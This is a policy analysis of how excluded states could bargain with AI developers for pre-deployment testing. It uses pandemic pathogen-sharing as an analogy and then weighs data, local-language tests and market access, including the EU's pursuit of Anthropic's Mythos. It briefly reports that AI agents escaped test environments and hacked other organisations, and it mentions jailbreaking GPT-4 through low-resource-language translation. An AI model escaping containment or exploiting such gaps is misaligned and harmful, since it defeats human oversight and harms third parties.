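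For many of these governments, the experience of COVID-19 matters more than the legal details. Caribbean states told negotiators in July that pathogens and sequences had been shared promptly in that pandemic, but small islands had still received vaccines last because they had little purchasing power. In November, Indonesia, speaking for the Group for Equity, said that no country wanted its response to depend on charity, which is almost exactly what Supari said in 2007.

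Contracts signed at access are compatible with conditions on sale, and Love's text would allow WHO to use both. Access contracts could cover training, scientific credit and early cooperation, while conditions on sale would also apply to companies that had obtained a virus elsewhere. But providers may fear that if benefits came to depend on sale, rich states would ask them to drop their conditions on access and then fail to enforce the conditions on sale.

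### American agreements with individual countries

President Trump began withdrawing the United States from WHO when he took office in 2025, and the country is not taking part in the talks. It has instead sought pathogens directly from the countries it gives health aid to. Under a strategy published in September 2025, it offers each country a five-year memorandum in which American funding declines while the country's own health spending rises (KFF, *America First MOU Bilateral Global Health Agreements*, 2026).

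Washington also asked for a separate specimen-sharing agreement. Health Policy Watch's *US Ties Global Health Aid to Data Sharing on Pathogens* reported that a draft required countries to send samples and sequences within five days of detecting a dangerous pathogen. Countries would have to share for 25 years, but the aid ran only from 2026 to 2030.

Think Global Health's *Tracking the America First Bilateral Health Agreements* counts 36 memoranda covering at least $26.7 billion in spending, an average of about $740 million per country. Far fewer countries are known to have signed specimen agreements. Public Citizen's *Trump Pathogen Agreements and Global Equity Proposals* (2026) lists eleven, all in Africa, including the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Uganda.

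Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, examined seven of the specimen agreements and found that they offered partners little in return. Under the standard text, the United States will "prioritize" the partner's access to resulting products, but only after meeting its own needs and at the same price it pays. The clause covers only products based "primarily" on the partner's specimens. Many vaccines combine material from several sources, so Washington could often argue that the clause did not apply.

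The standard text also lets the United States pass specimens to up to ten outside partners, such as drug companies, which would owe the supplying country nothing. Nigeria, Mozambique and Uganda negotiated a right to know when this happens, although their versions also dropped the limit of ten. Nigeria and Uganda also secured acknowledgement in publications. These countries had some bargaining power, but they used it separately and got different terms.

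Other states refused specimen-sharing agreements. A Kenyan official said that Kenya had agreed to joint testing of outbreak specimens instead of signing one, and Tanzania's health minister said that Tanzania had not signed one either. Zimbabwe and Ghana left their negotiations over data and specimens, according to the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington. Speaking for 50 African states, Zimbabwe had earlier told WHO's negotiators that pathogens should be shared "exclusively" through the new system (Health Policy Watch's *African Countries Affirm Support for Multilateral Pandemic Agreement*).

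The agreements did not cause the original deadlock. The United States signed its first memoranda, with Kenya and Rwanda, in the same week of December 2025 that the fourth round ended with the two sides far apart. The providers have also stayed diplomatically united. The Africa Group presented its federated model in July 2026, after many of its members had signed with Washington. Cullinan (2026) reported in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that almost every regional bloc that spoke at the opening of the eighth round in September called for contracts.

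The damage is more to the value of the joint position. Syam (2025) warned in *The US Bilateral Specimen Sharing Agreement in the Proposed PEPFAR MOUs* that giving priority to a country outside the Pandemic Agreement could weaken the multilateral system. An American company that can get a Congolese virus from its own government has less reason to sign a contract with WHO. With invented values of V = 100 and c = 10, raising s from 0.2 to 0.6 cuts the concession in the bargaining formula from 35 to 15, even if every provider keeps voting the same way in Geneva.

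African governments could limit the damage. Public Citizen notes that the specimen agreements allow countries to share through common databases instead of sending material directly to the US government. If all the signatories did this, and the databases required users to accept the PABS terms, American companies would have to accept them too. But the signatories would have to act together, and a country that depends on American money for its HIV clinics may not want to go first.

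### Copyable files and separate deals

A laboratory that holds a live virus can refuse requests for it, but anyone who has downloaded a genetic sequence can easily pass on a perfect copy. The Brussels Times' *Open access or open extraction* describes how, after a Brazilian sequence entered the international system, nothing recorded who downloaded it or which products it contributed to. The provider lost its leverage over that sequence with the first upload, though it may still have leverage over the next variant or over live virus for testing products.

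Separate deals also weaken providers because signing can make sense for each country even if all of them would do better by refusing. A health minister who signs with Washington gets money for clinics now, but signing weakens the bargain that all the providers can strike with manufacturers, and that harm may not appear until the next pandemic.

Copying makes this problem much worse, because if a genetic sequence is enough, one cooperative country with the same outbreak can supply everybody. When laboratories needed live viruses, and fresh ones every year, a single country that shared while others refused could replace only part of what was withheld.

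## Bargaining with data

Much of the data that AI developers want is as easy to copy as a genetic sequence. But a state could try to withhold several kinds of data, and it controls some much better than others.

| What a state might withhold | Who controls it | How easily a developer can replace it | What law could stop its export | Cost to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and speech already on the open web | Website owners, and anyone with a copy | Very easily in major languages | Copyright, for future copying only | Weaker models in its own languages |
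| New local-language recordings and public-sector records | Ministries, hospitals, broadcasters, universities | With difficulty, if the material is specialised or rare | Privacy law, data localisation, licences | Weaker local services and lost income |
| Records of how people use AI products | Mostly the developer | Fairly easily, from users elsewhere | Privacy law, data localisation | Possible loss of the product |
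| The labour of data workers | Workers and outsourcing firms | Easily for general tasks | Labour law and licensing of firms | Lost wages, immediately |

A government cannot take back web pages that crawlers (programs that copy pages in bulk) collected years ago. Records that a hospital or national broadcaster has never published are more useful for bargaining, because no developer has a copy yet. How much a developer loses when data disappears can partly be measured, and researchers were studying it well before ChatGPT was released.

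### Data strikes in early simulations

*Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) defines data leverage as the power people have over technology companies that depend on data people generate. It describes three ways to use that power: people can withhold or delete their data (a data strike), deliberately supply misleading data (data poisoning), or give their data to a competitor (conscious data contribution). Poisoning would be a poor choice for an excluded state, because developers would have good reason never to let a government that sabotages models test one.

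Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019), in *Data Strikes*, had already simulated a strike against a system that recommends films. They used a million ratings by 6,040 users of the website MovieLens and proceeded as follows:

1. Pick a share of the users at random and delete all their ratings.
2. Retrain the system on the remaining ratings.
3. Have the system rank films for each user, and count how many of its top picks the user had actually rated 4 or 5 out of 5. Strikers still count, but the system can only rank films for them by average rating.
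4. Repeat with new random groups, 250 times for each size of strike.

With everyone's data, the film recommendation system found 77.4% of the films that users liked. A strike by 30% of users cut this to 76.7%. Generic recommendations would have found about 76%, so the strike removed about half of the benefit of personalisation. A strike by 37.5% of users reduced the system's performance to that of an algorithm from 1999.

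Strikes did less damage to a larger system. With 20 million ratings, a 30% strike removed 37% of the benefit, and most of that loss fell on the strikers. Users who left their data in the system lost only about 4%. A strike of that size would also be hard to organise, since at Netflix it would have needed about 55 million subscribers, according to Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike*.

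India has about 18% of the world's people and Kenya less than 1%, so no single country could supply 30% of the users of a global product. But a country's data is not a random sample. When half of the women in the smaller dataset went on strike, recommendations for the other women worsened about four times as much as those for men. When half of the under-18s did so, the ratio was nine. A state that withheld text in Swahili would similarly damage mostly the model's Swahili, and therefore mostly harm its own citizens. This differs greatly from H5N1, where rich countries needed Indonesia's samples to protect their own people.

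Giving data to a rival worked better in simulations. *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage” Against Technology Companies?* (Vincent and Hecht, 2021) modelled a large company and a small competitor on four tasks, such as recommending films and classifying images. If 20% of users gave the competitor their data, it closed at least 80% of the gap between a poor baseline and the large company's performance. If 30% of users gave the competitor their data and also deleted that data from the large company's systems, the deletion closed at most another 5 percentage points of the gap.

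A state could offer its data to a domestic developer, or to a maker of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That might worry an American developer more than refusing to share the data would, particularly if the rival were Chinese. But a frontier model also needs enormous computing power, so the rival would probably catch up only in the language or subject that the data covered.

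### What language models lose when websites opt out

The early simulations used small systems that each did one task. The experiment by Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, is a better guide to language models. They took a large collection of educational web pages and removed every site that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, which cut 8% of the text. They then trained one small model on the full collection and another on the reduced one, using the same amount of text for each.

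On ten tests of general knowledge, the model with full access averaged 42.5% and the restricted model 42.8%. Excluding another 1,158 news publishers made almost no difference. One reason is that websites republish each other's work. Passages matching New York Times articles appeared in 0.35% of the documents in the full collection and 0.27% of those in the reduced one.

The restricted model did do worse at resisting false claims and at recalling facts from tables and lists. Leaving out major medical publishers also lowered performance in biomedicine. General text therefore seems very easy to replace (a high s in the bargaining formula), and specialised text less so.

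Fan and colleagues used a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Frontier models are far larger and may get more out of rare sources, so the experiment is only a rough guide to them. It is also of little use for judging languages with few websites, where a developer has less spare text to fill a gap. Seven languages dominate online content, according to CODI, a coalition that campaigns for wider language coverage. But websites in smaller languages may opt out less. For *Apertus* (2025), an open Swiss model, removing sites that blocked AI crawlers eliminated more text in English than in other languages.

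Developers can also replace missing text with synthetic data, which is text written by a model. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) points out that AI companies try to train on the output of each other's leading models. If one developer obtains a state's data, others may therefore learn from it indirectly. Synthetic data is probably a poor substitute on subjects that existing models cover poorly, such as the idioms of a small language or the mix of cases at a rural hospital.

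Researchers have also studied algorithmic collective action, in which a group does not withhold data but coordinates changes to the data it supplies so that a model learns something the group wants. *Sync or Sink* (2025) found that this can work less well if members carry out the plan inconsistently, so organisers may do better with a small, well-coordinated group than a large, loose one. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) extends the analysis to several groups acting at once. Both papers give an alliance of states reason for caution, because its members would speak different languages and want different things from developers.

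### Unpublished records and data localisation

Unpublished government records are the most promising training data for a state to bargain with. A health ministry may hold millions of patient records that no web crawler has collected, and the medical result above suggests that such records could be hard to replace.

Data localisation laws, which require organisations to keep certain data inside the country, can stop these records from leaving. Since 2019, for example, Indonesia has required public bodies to store their data domestically, with some exceptions. A state could use such a law in bargaining by offering a developer supervised access to the records in return for, say, a chance to test the developer's next model.

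The deal would have to cover the trained model as well as the records. Otherwise the developer could train a model on the records in Jakarta and take it abroad without moving the records themselves. Even a well-drafted deal gives the state strong leverage only once per dataset, although new records keep accumulating. Trade agreements may also restrict data localisation rules.

Withholding data also has a drawback for the state, because medical AI may serve Indonesian patients less well if no developer trains on their data. Selling access carries a different risk. Anonymized hospital records can sometimes still identify people, and a government that traded them for a diplomatic advantage could lose patients' trust.

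### Licences that require something in return

The SMTA2 is the contract under which companies receive pandemic flu viruses. Its closest equivalent for data is a licence that ties the use of a dataset to benefits for the people who made it. Legal scholars at the University of Pretoria developed one for African datasets, the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence. Users in Africa and other developing countries may use and adapt the data on terms close to those of an ordinary open licence. Users elsewhere must also provide a benefit, not necessarily money, to the community behind the data.

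Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, sets stricter terms for the use of its recordings. Under its Kaitiakitanga ("guardianship") licence, users need permission and their projects must benefit Māori. The broadcaster presents itself as the data's guardian, not its owner.

These licences are much weaker than the SMTA2 in practice. A language community has no equivalent of WHO to bargain for it, so it has to negotiate alone with a far richer company and may have to sue that company in a foreign court. Before suing, it would have to discover the breach, which is as difficult as tracing a genetic sequence in a trained model. No court is publicly known to have enforced either licence against an AI developer.

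Developers can also get around a licence by collecting similar material elsewhere. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-recognition model whose training data included more than 1,000 hours of Māori audio from the web. Te Hiku's control over its own archive did not extend to other recordings of the language.

States have a version of the same problem, because many languages cross borders. A developer could collect Swahili recordings in Tanzania if Kenya restricted them, or Hausa recordings in Niger if Nigeria did. A language spoken mainly in one country gives that country's government a stronger position, but such languages usually have fewer speakers and a smaller market.

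Vincent, Prewitt and Li want producers to pool their data and bargain through a trusted organisation. They argue that competition drives the price of information towards zero because copies cost almost nothing, so producers can earn a return only by limiting who gets it. They acknowledge that publishers and other companies might break competition law by acting together. Governments that pooled their data would probably face less legal risk, but they would still have to stop any member of the group from making a separate deal.

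Many of the organisations involved are currently moving towards free access instead. In September 2026, 60 organisations committed to helping an estimated 3.4 billion people use AI in their own languages within five years. The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation among them, along with Senegal's telecommunications ministry, the Ethiopia AI Institute and Masakhane, a network of African language researchers. They plan to pool language data under open licences so that any developer can use it.

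The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* does call for consent when collecting data, and for value to flow back to communities through local ownership and training. But the commitment sets no price or share, and the coalition will work out its governance over the coming year. Open data may well be the better choice for farmers and patients who need an AI model that works in their language. But it removes most of the leverage of a government that hoped to trade the same data for a role in testing, because a developer that can download the data has no reason to negotiate.

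### Usage records and the New Delhi commitments

AI developers hold most records of how people use their products, so a state would have to request those records before it could withhold them. It could, however, order companies to keep its residents' conversations in the country or not to train on them. The developers would lose some insight into local needs but could still learn from users elsewhere.

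Deleting old records may achieve little if the company keeps a model that has already learned from them. A government with authority over the company can order it to delete the model too. Vincent and colleagues cite a 2021 case in which the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them. However, an excluded state's regulator may have very little authority over a developer in San Francisco.

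At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, usage data became something that developers offered to governments. On 19 February India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere among the companies that joined, as well as the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. They made two commitments:

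1. To publish statistical insights from anonymised and aggregated usage data, as evidence for policy on jobs, skills and economic change.
2. To strengthen evaluations of how well AI systems work across languages, cultures and real uses, especially in the Global South.

Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) reports that, the day after the announcement, Abhishek Singh of India's AI Mission said the companies had committed to "sharing usage data". The commitment seems narrower than that. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes companies analysing their own data and publishing the insights, so they would choose what to measure and publish. Such statistics could help a labour ministry, but they would not show whether an unreleased model is dangerous.

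The commitments are voluntary, and the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026) contains no timetable or means of checking compliance. India, the host, does not appear to have threatened to withhold anything. ORF America's *Impact, Development, and Deployment* notes the market opportunity in Indian languages, so the companies had commercial reasons to promise better multilingual performance anyway.

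Research groups began to follow up on the evaluation commitment immediately. The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which several research institutions launched at the summit, made multilingual benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) one of its first projects. In April, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) welcomed the commitment in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, but warned that it could become a box-checking exercise. They wanted evaluators to be independent of the companies and complained that existing access schemes let developers choose who examines them. The September language commitment added a promise of benchmarks to track progress, but again did not give any government access to a model before release.

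The next AI summit is in Geneva in 2027, according to Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*. Excluded states could use it to ask for a date by which companies will publish their test results, and for the right to run some of the tests themselves.

### Countries that host data workers

In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), three researchers with ties to Kenya's ILINA Program, proposed that developing countries use their role in training AI as leverage. They based part of their argument on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. They argued that if RLHF remained crucial and a country remained an attractive place to do it, that country's domestic rules would matter to the whole world.

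Abungu and colleagues wanted these countries to help prevent a global catastrophe, and did not propose trading labour for a place in pre-deployment testing. But a government that can set conditions on the labour could in principle use them for either purpose.

The work has since changed in ways that weaken the proposal. Developers now use AI models to rate many answers, and they train models on mathematics and programming tasks that software can mark. They still pay well for human judgement, but increasingly for that of specialists. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) cites a report that Mercor, which connects AI developers with experts, was earning at a rate of $450 million a year in September 2025. Developers can hire doctors, lawyers and engineers in many countries, so they do not depend on any one country for this work.

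Even in the early days, a supplier could leave without doing the developer much harm. Sama, a contractor with workers in Nairobi, stopped labelling text for OpenAI in February 2022, months earlier than planned, and OpenAI still launched ChatGPT that November.

Organised workers can win more when an employer has trouble replacing them. After the 2023 strike by American film and television writers, studios accepted limits on how they could use AI in writers' work. But as *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes, the agreement left open whether studios could train models on the writers' scripts. The writers had withheld new scripts during the strike, but the studios already had the old ones.

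Withholding data work would also be expensive for a state from the first day. Workers would lose their wages, outsourcing firms might move to a neighbouring country, and individuals could keep working online for foreign platforms. In the bargaining formula, both c (the state's own loss) and s would be high, which leaves the state almost nothing to bargain with. A government could more realistically use labour law to secure better pay and mental health care for these workers, which is worth doing for its own sake. The main exception to easy replacement is work that needs speakers of a particular language, and some of the most useful such work is in testing.

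### Offering tests in under-served languages

Tests of AI models are scarce in most languages. Bhatia and colleagues cite a Microsoft Research survey in which many languages with millions of speakers appeared in only one benchmark. India has 22 official languages, and Singh said the country lacked benchmarks for judging models in them. Masakhane's African Language Hub is working on 50 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages.

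Translating English tests does not solve the problem. At the launch of the Global South network, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example from maternal health. The local expression for a woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water", so a model could miss an emergency. A translated health test may also contain the wrong questions. For example, tuberculosis is common in India and much rarer in the West, so a test written for American patients might barely cover it.

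A good test therefore needs people who know how users speak and what they are likely to ask. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, worked with Indian community health workers on a set of tests called Samiksha. The health workers supplied the terms people use and told the developers how long people wanted answers to be.

Such tests also matter to foreign governments, because safeguards are only as strong as their weakest point. In 2023, researchers at Brown University got GPT-4 to answer harmful requests by translating them into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Developers have strengthened their safeguards since then, but an attacker anywhere can still look for the language in which a model's safeguards work least well. A gap in Zulu is therefore a risk to people in London and Washington too. Withholding training data mostly harms the language's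 own speakers, so the other side has much more reason to care about test data.

Private tests also keep their value better than training data. Vincent, Prewitt and Li argue that assessing a powerful AI system requires information the system has not seen. Once a state publishes its questions, later models may be trained on them and score well without being any safer. A state that keeps its questions private can use them on each new model, which meets the condition that the other side's need should recur.

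A developer could let a state's testers put their private questions to an unreleased model through a secure connection. Alternatively, the state could entrust its questions to the UK AI Security Institute or CAISI, which already have access, and receive the results. The second arrangement would be easier to get because the developer would not have to trust another government with its model. The state would be only on the first rung of the ladder, being told results, but it would learn them before the model's release. It could also send specialists to help interpret the answers, and they would gain experience that might later justify direct access.

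The offer has limits because a developer can hire Zulu speakers and write its own tests, as Microsoft's work in India shows, and people who speak a language often live in many countries. The developer may also care too little about the results. Amir Banifatemi, the chief responsible AI officer at the technology company Cognizant, said at the network's launch that "there is no penalty of not being safe". Without a penalty, a developer loses little by releasing a model that nobody has tested in Hausa. American and British evaluators have a stronger security interest in the results, so a state might do better to approach them first.

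Tests in local languages would also cover only part of what pre-deployment testers examine. They can show whether a model refuses a dangerous request in Hausa, but they are less useful for finding out whether it can break into a company network.

Refusing to share a test would cost a state little money, but it would leave its own people using models with unknown faults. Offering the test on the condition that the state learns the results before a model's release would avoid this problem and give evaluators a test they lack. The offer is probably most valuable in the next few years, because the open benchmarks that developers and foundations promised in September would give evaluators a substitute once available.

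## Bargaining with market access

A developer that loses one source of data can often find another, but a country's customers are harder to replace. In the bargaining formula, V is now what the developer earns in a market, and s is the share it could recover by selling elsewhere. The state's own loss, c, is the harm to its people and companies from going without the product, plus any harm from retaliation. Usually s is low, because losing a customer in Munich does not create a new one in Seoul. It rises when developers are short of computing power, since they can then sell the freed capacity elsewhere.

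### Four ways to use a market

A government can block a product, require a licence to sell it, fine its maker, or allow its sale only after an evaluation.

| Measure | What it needs in law | What it needs in administration | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | A power to order internet providers and app stores to cut off a service | A few officials and cooperative internet providers | Users can get around it, and businesses may reach the model through a foreign cloud |
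| Licence | A statute forbidding sale without permission | An office that can judge applications quickly | Useful products arrive late or never |
| Fine | Authority over the developer, and a right of appeal | Investigators, lawyers and a way to collect | A company with no assets in the country may not pay |
| Sale conditional on evaluation | A statute saying what testers may see, and when | Skilled testers and secure facilities | The developer may prefer to leave |

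Almost any state can block an online service, though its own citizens may object. In July 2022 Indonesia blocked PayPal and several other services for failing to register with the government. Within days it temporarily unblocked PayPal because people could not access their money.

Only the last measure leads directly to a role in testing. Like James Love's plan for medicines, it applies to anyone who wants to sell a product, wherever they developed it. A state without testers could use a simpler version, requiring developers to give its regulator the results of evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute or the American centre, CAISI. The state would then be on the first rung of the ladder of inclusion, being told results, but it could insist on receiving them before the product went on sale.

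### What the EU's AI Act allows

No other foreign market has a law as strong as the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), its rules for general-purpose models bind any provider that places one on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them as follows:

1. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, asks a developer for documents and information.
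2. If the answers are insufficient, or if the office wants to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, it can evaluate the model itself. It may first discuss the developer's own tests and safeguards with the company.
3. The Commission issues a decision saying what access it needs and by when. It can appoint independent experts to do the testing.
4. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

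The European Commission's *Article 92*, which sets out the evaluation power, mentions access to source code. The Commission's detailed rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), go much further and let testers ask for the model's weights (its trained parameters), the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the company turn off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing.

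A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*.

Governments that want to test models before release face a timing problem. A company places a model on the market when it first makes it available in the EU, and the Act exempts research. The Commission's power is therefore mainly to test models already on the market, which leaves the EU outside the small group that tests models before deployment. As a partial exception, the Commission can keep a model off the EU market in urgent cases while it investigates, but it needs initial evidence of a breach, which is hard to get without having tested the model.

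Staffing is another limit. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) writes that the unit overseeing the riskiest models is small and that qualified outside evaluators are even scarcer. He cites the organisation Pour Demain, which recommends that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The independence rules may reduce the supply of evaluators further, because the Commission must consider whether an expert has had a contract with the developer in the past year, and many of the best evaluators have worked for the companies.

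The first enforcement cases concern incidents in the summer of 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and hacked other organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests about security, external evaluation and how people's use of the models is monitored. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December, and formal proceedings seemed likely that month or in January.

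These cases matter for pre-deployment testing because the incidents happened during tests. Some lawyers think the Act doesn't apply to them because of its research exemption. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that view prevails, the Act would cover some of what developers do before release, and the Commission would have a much stronger basis for asking to see models at that stage.

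### The EU's pursuit of Mythos

The Commission started asking for Mythos soon after Anthropic announced it in April 2026. The model was finding flaws in software that European banks and governments run, but they could not see the findings. The European Central Bank called euro-area banks together to discuss the danger, and finance ministers demanded access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*.

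For weeks the Commission made no progress in its talks with Anthropic. In early May the company declined to attend a European Parliament hearing on Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. The AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told the hearing that talks had not produced access, but that from 2 August Anthropic would be under her office's jurisdiction if it wanted to operate in the EU. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said more bluntly that once the office's enforcement powers began, the Commission would make sure it got any access it needed.

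Anthropic may have had several reasons to hold back. Schaefer (2026) reports in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that Washington opposed wider access on security grounds. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher quoted in the article, thought Anthropic might be choosing only the best outside testers to limit leaks and bureaucracy. He called the AI Office "an unknown quantity", while the UK institute had a proven record.

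George Osborne, the former British chancellor who now handles OpenAI's relations with governments, wrote to the European Commission offering access to a new model with strong cyber abilities. OpenAI also promised access to European businesses and governments, along with briefings from its engineers. The Commission welcomed the offer on 11 May and said it would like something similar from Anthropic, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026).

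Commission officials flew to San Francisco at the end of May, as Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) had reported they would. That weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that it would let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, join Project Glasswing. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) first reported the decision on 1 June.

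The offer began a longer negotiation. According to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, it was unclear how far Anthropic could reach into EU systems while European bodies used the model. The EU also had to show that it could keep the model safe. A source close to the talks said in Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* that the priority was a framework for secure access. A US export-control order then took the model offline worldwide for most of the second half of June. When the model returned, only approved American organisations could use it at first.

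On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). That model was already out of date, and neither ENISA nor the UK institute had received the newer Mythos 5.1. ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. After five months of effort, the EU had reached the third rung of the ladder, using a restricted model for its own defence.

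### Why Anthropic agreed

The sequence fits an explanation based on market power. The Commission warned that it would soon be able to demand access, and Anthropic offered some access two months before the deadline. By settling early, the company could negotiate the terms and deal with a cyber agency. If it had waited, it might have faced a regulator's order backed by a fine.

But the threat was legally weaker than it sounded. Anthropic was not selling Mythos in Europe in the spring, so it was doubtful that the Commission could have demanded the model even in August. The Commission does have the power to evaluate models, so The Next Web went too far in writing that the AI Act had no mechanism to compel an American company to share its most powerful model with regulators. But the claim is close to right for a model that the company keeps out of Europe. In June, Anthropic strengthened the Commission's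 position by extending Glasswing to European organisations and releasing Fable 5, which Techzine describes as Mythos with more restrictions.

Anthropic also had its own plans to widen access. On 2 June, the day after the ENISA news, it announced Glasswing's wider expansion, following several weeks of work with partners and the US government. The list in Glenbrook includes Japan and New Zealand, which had not threatened to force the company to hand over the model. NATO, which has no market to close, also joined the programme, according to Techzine. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already said in April that he wanted allied governments to use the technology (Dubois and Murgia, 2026, *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*).

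The effect of OpenAI's offer is harder to judge. It gave the EU another way to look for flaws in EU software, which improved the EU's alternative to a deal with Anthropic. It also threatened to leave Anthropic's rival with the better relationship in Brussels. Anthropic made its own offer about three weeks later. However, OpenAI may have been trying to earn goodwill before August. If so, the EU's market power was working through competition between developers, even if it did not worry Anthropic directly.

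The kind of access the EU received is probably the best evidence of why it received it. A company worried about the AI Office would have had most reason to satisfy that office, but Anthropic gave a defensive tool to a different agency, ENISA. The Commission's powers began in August, yet ENISA still did not get the newest model in September. Anthropic's planned expansion therefore seems to explain most of what happened. European pressure may well explain why the new members included a public EU body, and perhaps why OpenAI moved so early.

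*Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), by the Brussels research institute CEPS, concluded from the weeks of petitioning that the EU was "queuing" for an ecosystem it wanted to shape. It argued that the AI Office needs to be able to evaluate AI models' cyber abilities itself. The Commission is now preparing a secure testing platform with ENISA and its own Joint Research Centre, due by the end of 2026. The platform would at least answer doubts about whether the EU can handle a dangerous model safely.

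### Indonesia's block of Grok

Indonesia has a much smaller AI market than the EU and no comparable law, but in January 2026 it acted much faster. People were using Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. On 10 January Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, and Malaysia followed a day later. Malaysia restored access on 23 January. X then sent Indonesia's communications ministry a letter setting out measures against misuse, and Indonesia restored access on 1 February on condition that the problem did not return.

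The company did change the product. Just before the block, it had limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, a step critics thought inadequate. In mid-January it announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and that it would block users from generating such images where they were illegal.

Indonesia can claim only part of the credit. Britain's media regulator opened an investigation on 12 January, California's attorney general opened another two days later, and both could harm X much more than Indonesia could. Indonesia's block may have mattered mostly because it showed larger regulators early on that a government was willing to act.

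This was an easy case for Indonesia. The harm was visible and the images were illegal there. Indonesians had other chatbots to use, so the country lost little by blocking Grok, and the company could comply just by adding a filter. A request to test the next Grok before release would have been much harder to win, because the company would have had to give a foreign government access to an unreleased model, and Indonesia could not have pointed to any harm the model had already done.

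Indonesia received a promise about one kind of output. Officials can check compliance by using Grok and can block it again if the images return, so they can repeat the threat. But this arrangement does not let them assess the model's other dangers.

### What a market is worth to a developer

Anthropic's listing documents suggest how much revenue is at stake. About a third of its 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026) gives a more recent total of $16.3 billion for a half-year. If the foreign share has stayed the same, all other countries together accounted for about $5.4 billion of that, or $10.9 billion at an annual rate.

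Suppose the EU accounts for a third of the foreign revenue and a smaller country for 1%. Doubling the half-year figure gives annual revenue of $32.6 billion. The AI Act's maximum fine on that revenue would be about $980 million.

| | EU | Smaller country |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed annual revenue | $3.6 billion | $109 million |
| Share of the developer's total | 11% | 0.3% |
| A fine of 3% of worldwide turnover, in local revenue | About 3 months | About 9 years |

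On these assumptions, a developer would pay the fine to stay in the EU, because leaving would cost it more than the fine within a few months, but it would leave the smaller country rather than pay the same fine there. Copying the EU's penalties would therefore give a small state little extra leverage, since the most it can credibly threaten is the loss of its own market.

Large numbers of users do not necessarily change this. Anthropic's Economic Index, its regular study of how people use Claude, attributed about 22% of use to the United States in September 2025 and about 7% to India, the second-largest user. Yet the United States accounted for about two-thirds of the company's revenue that year. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the country shares cover the Claude app and leave out much of the business use. That omission is also the main reason for the gap, since subscriptions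 brought in less than 20% of revenue.

If 10 million people in a country use a chatbot and 2% of them pay $5 a month, the developer earns $12 million a year. A single bank that pays $50 a month for each of 20,000 employees brings in the same amount. Anthropic, at its recent rate, earns that much in a little over three hours. The free users consume computing power, so losing them could save the developer money in the short run.

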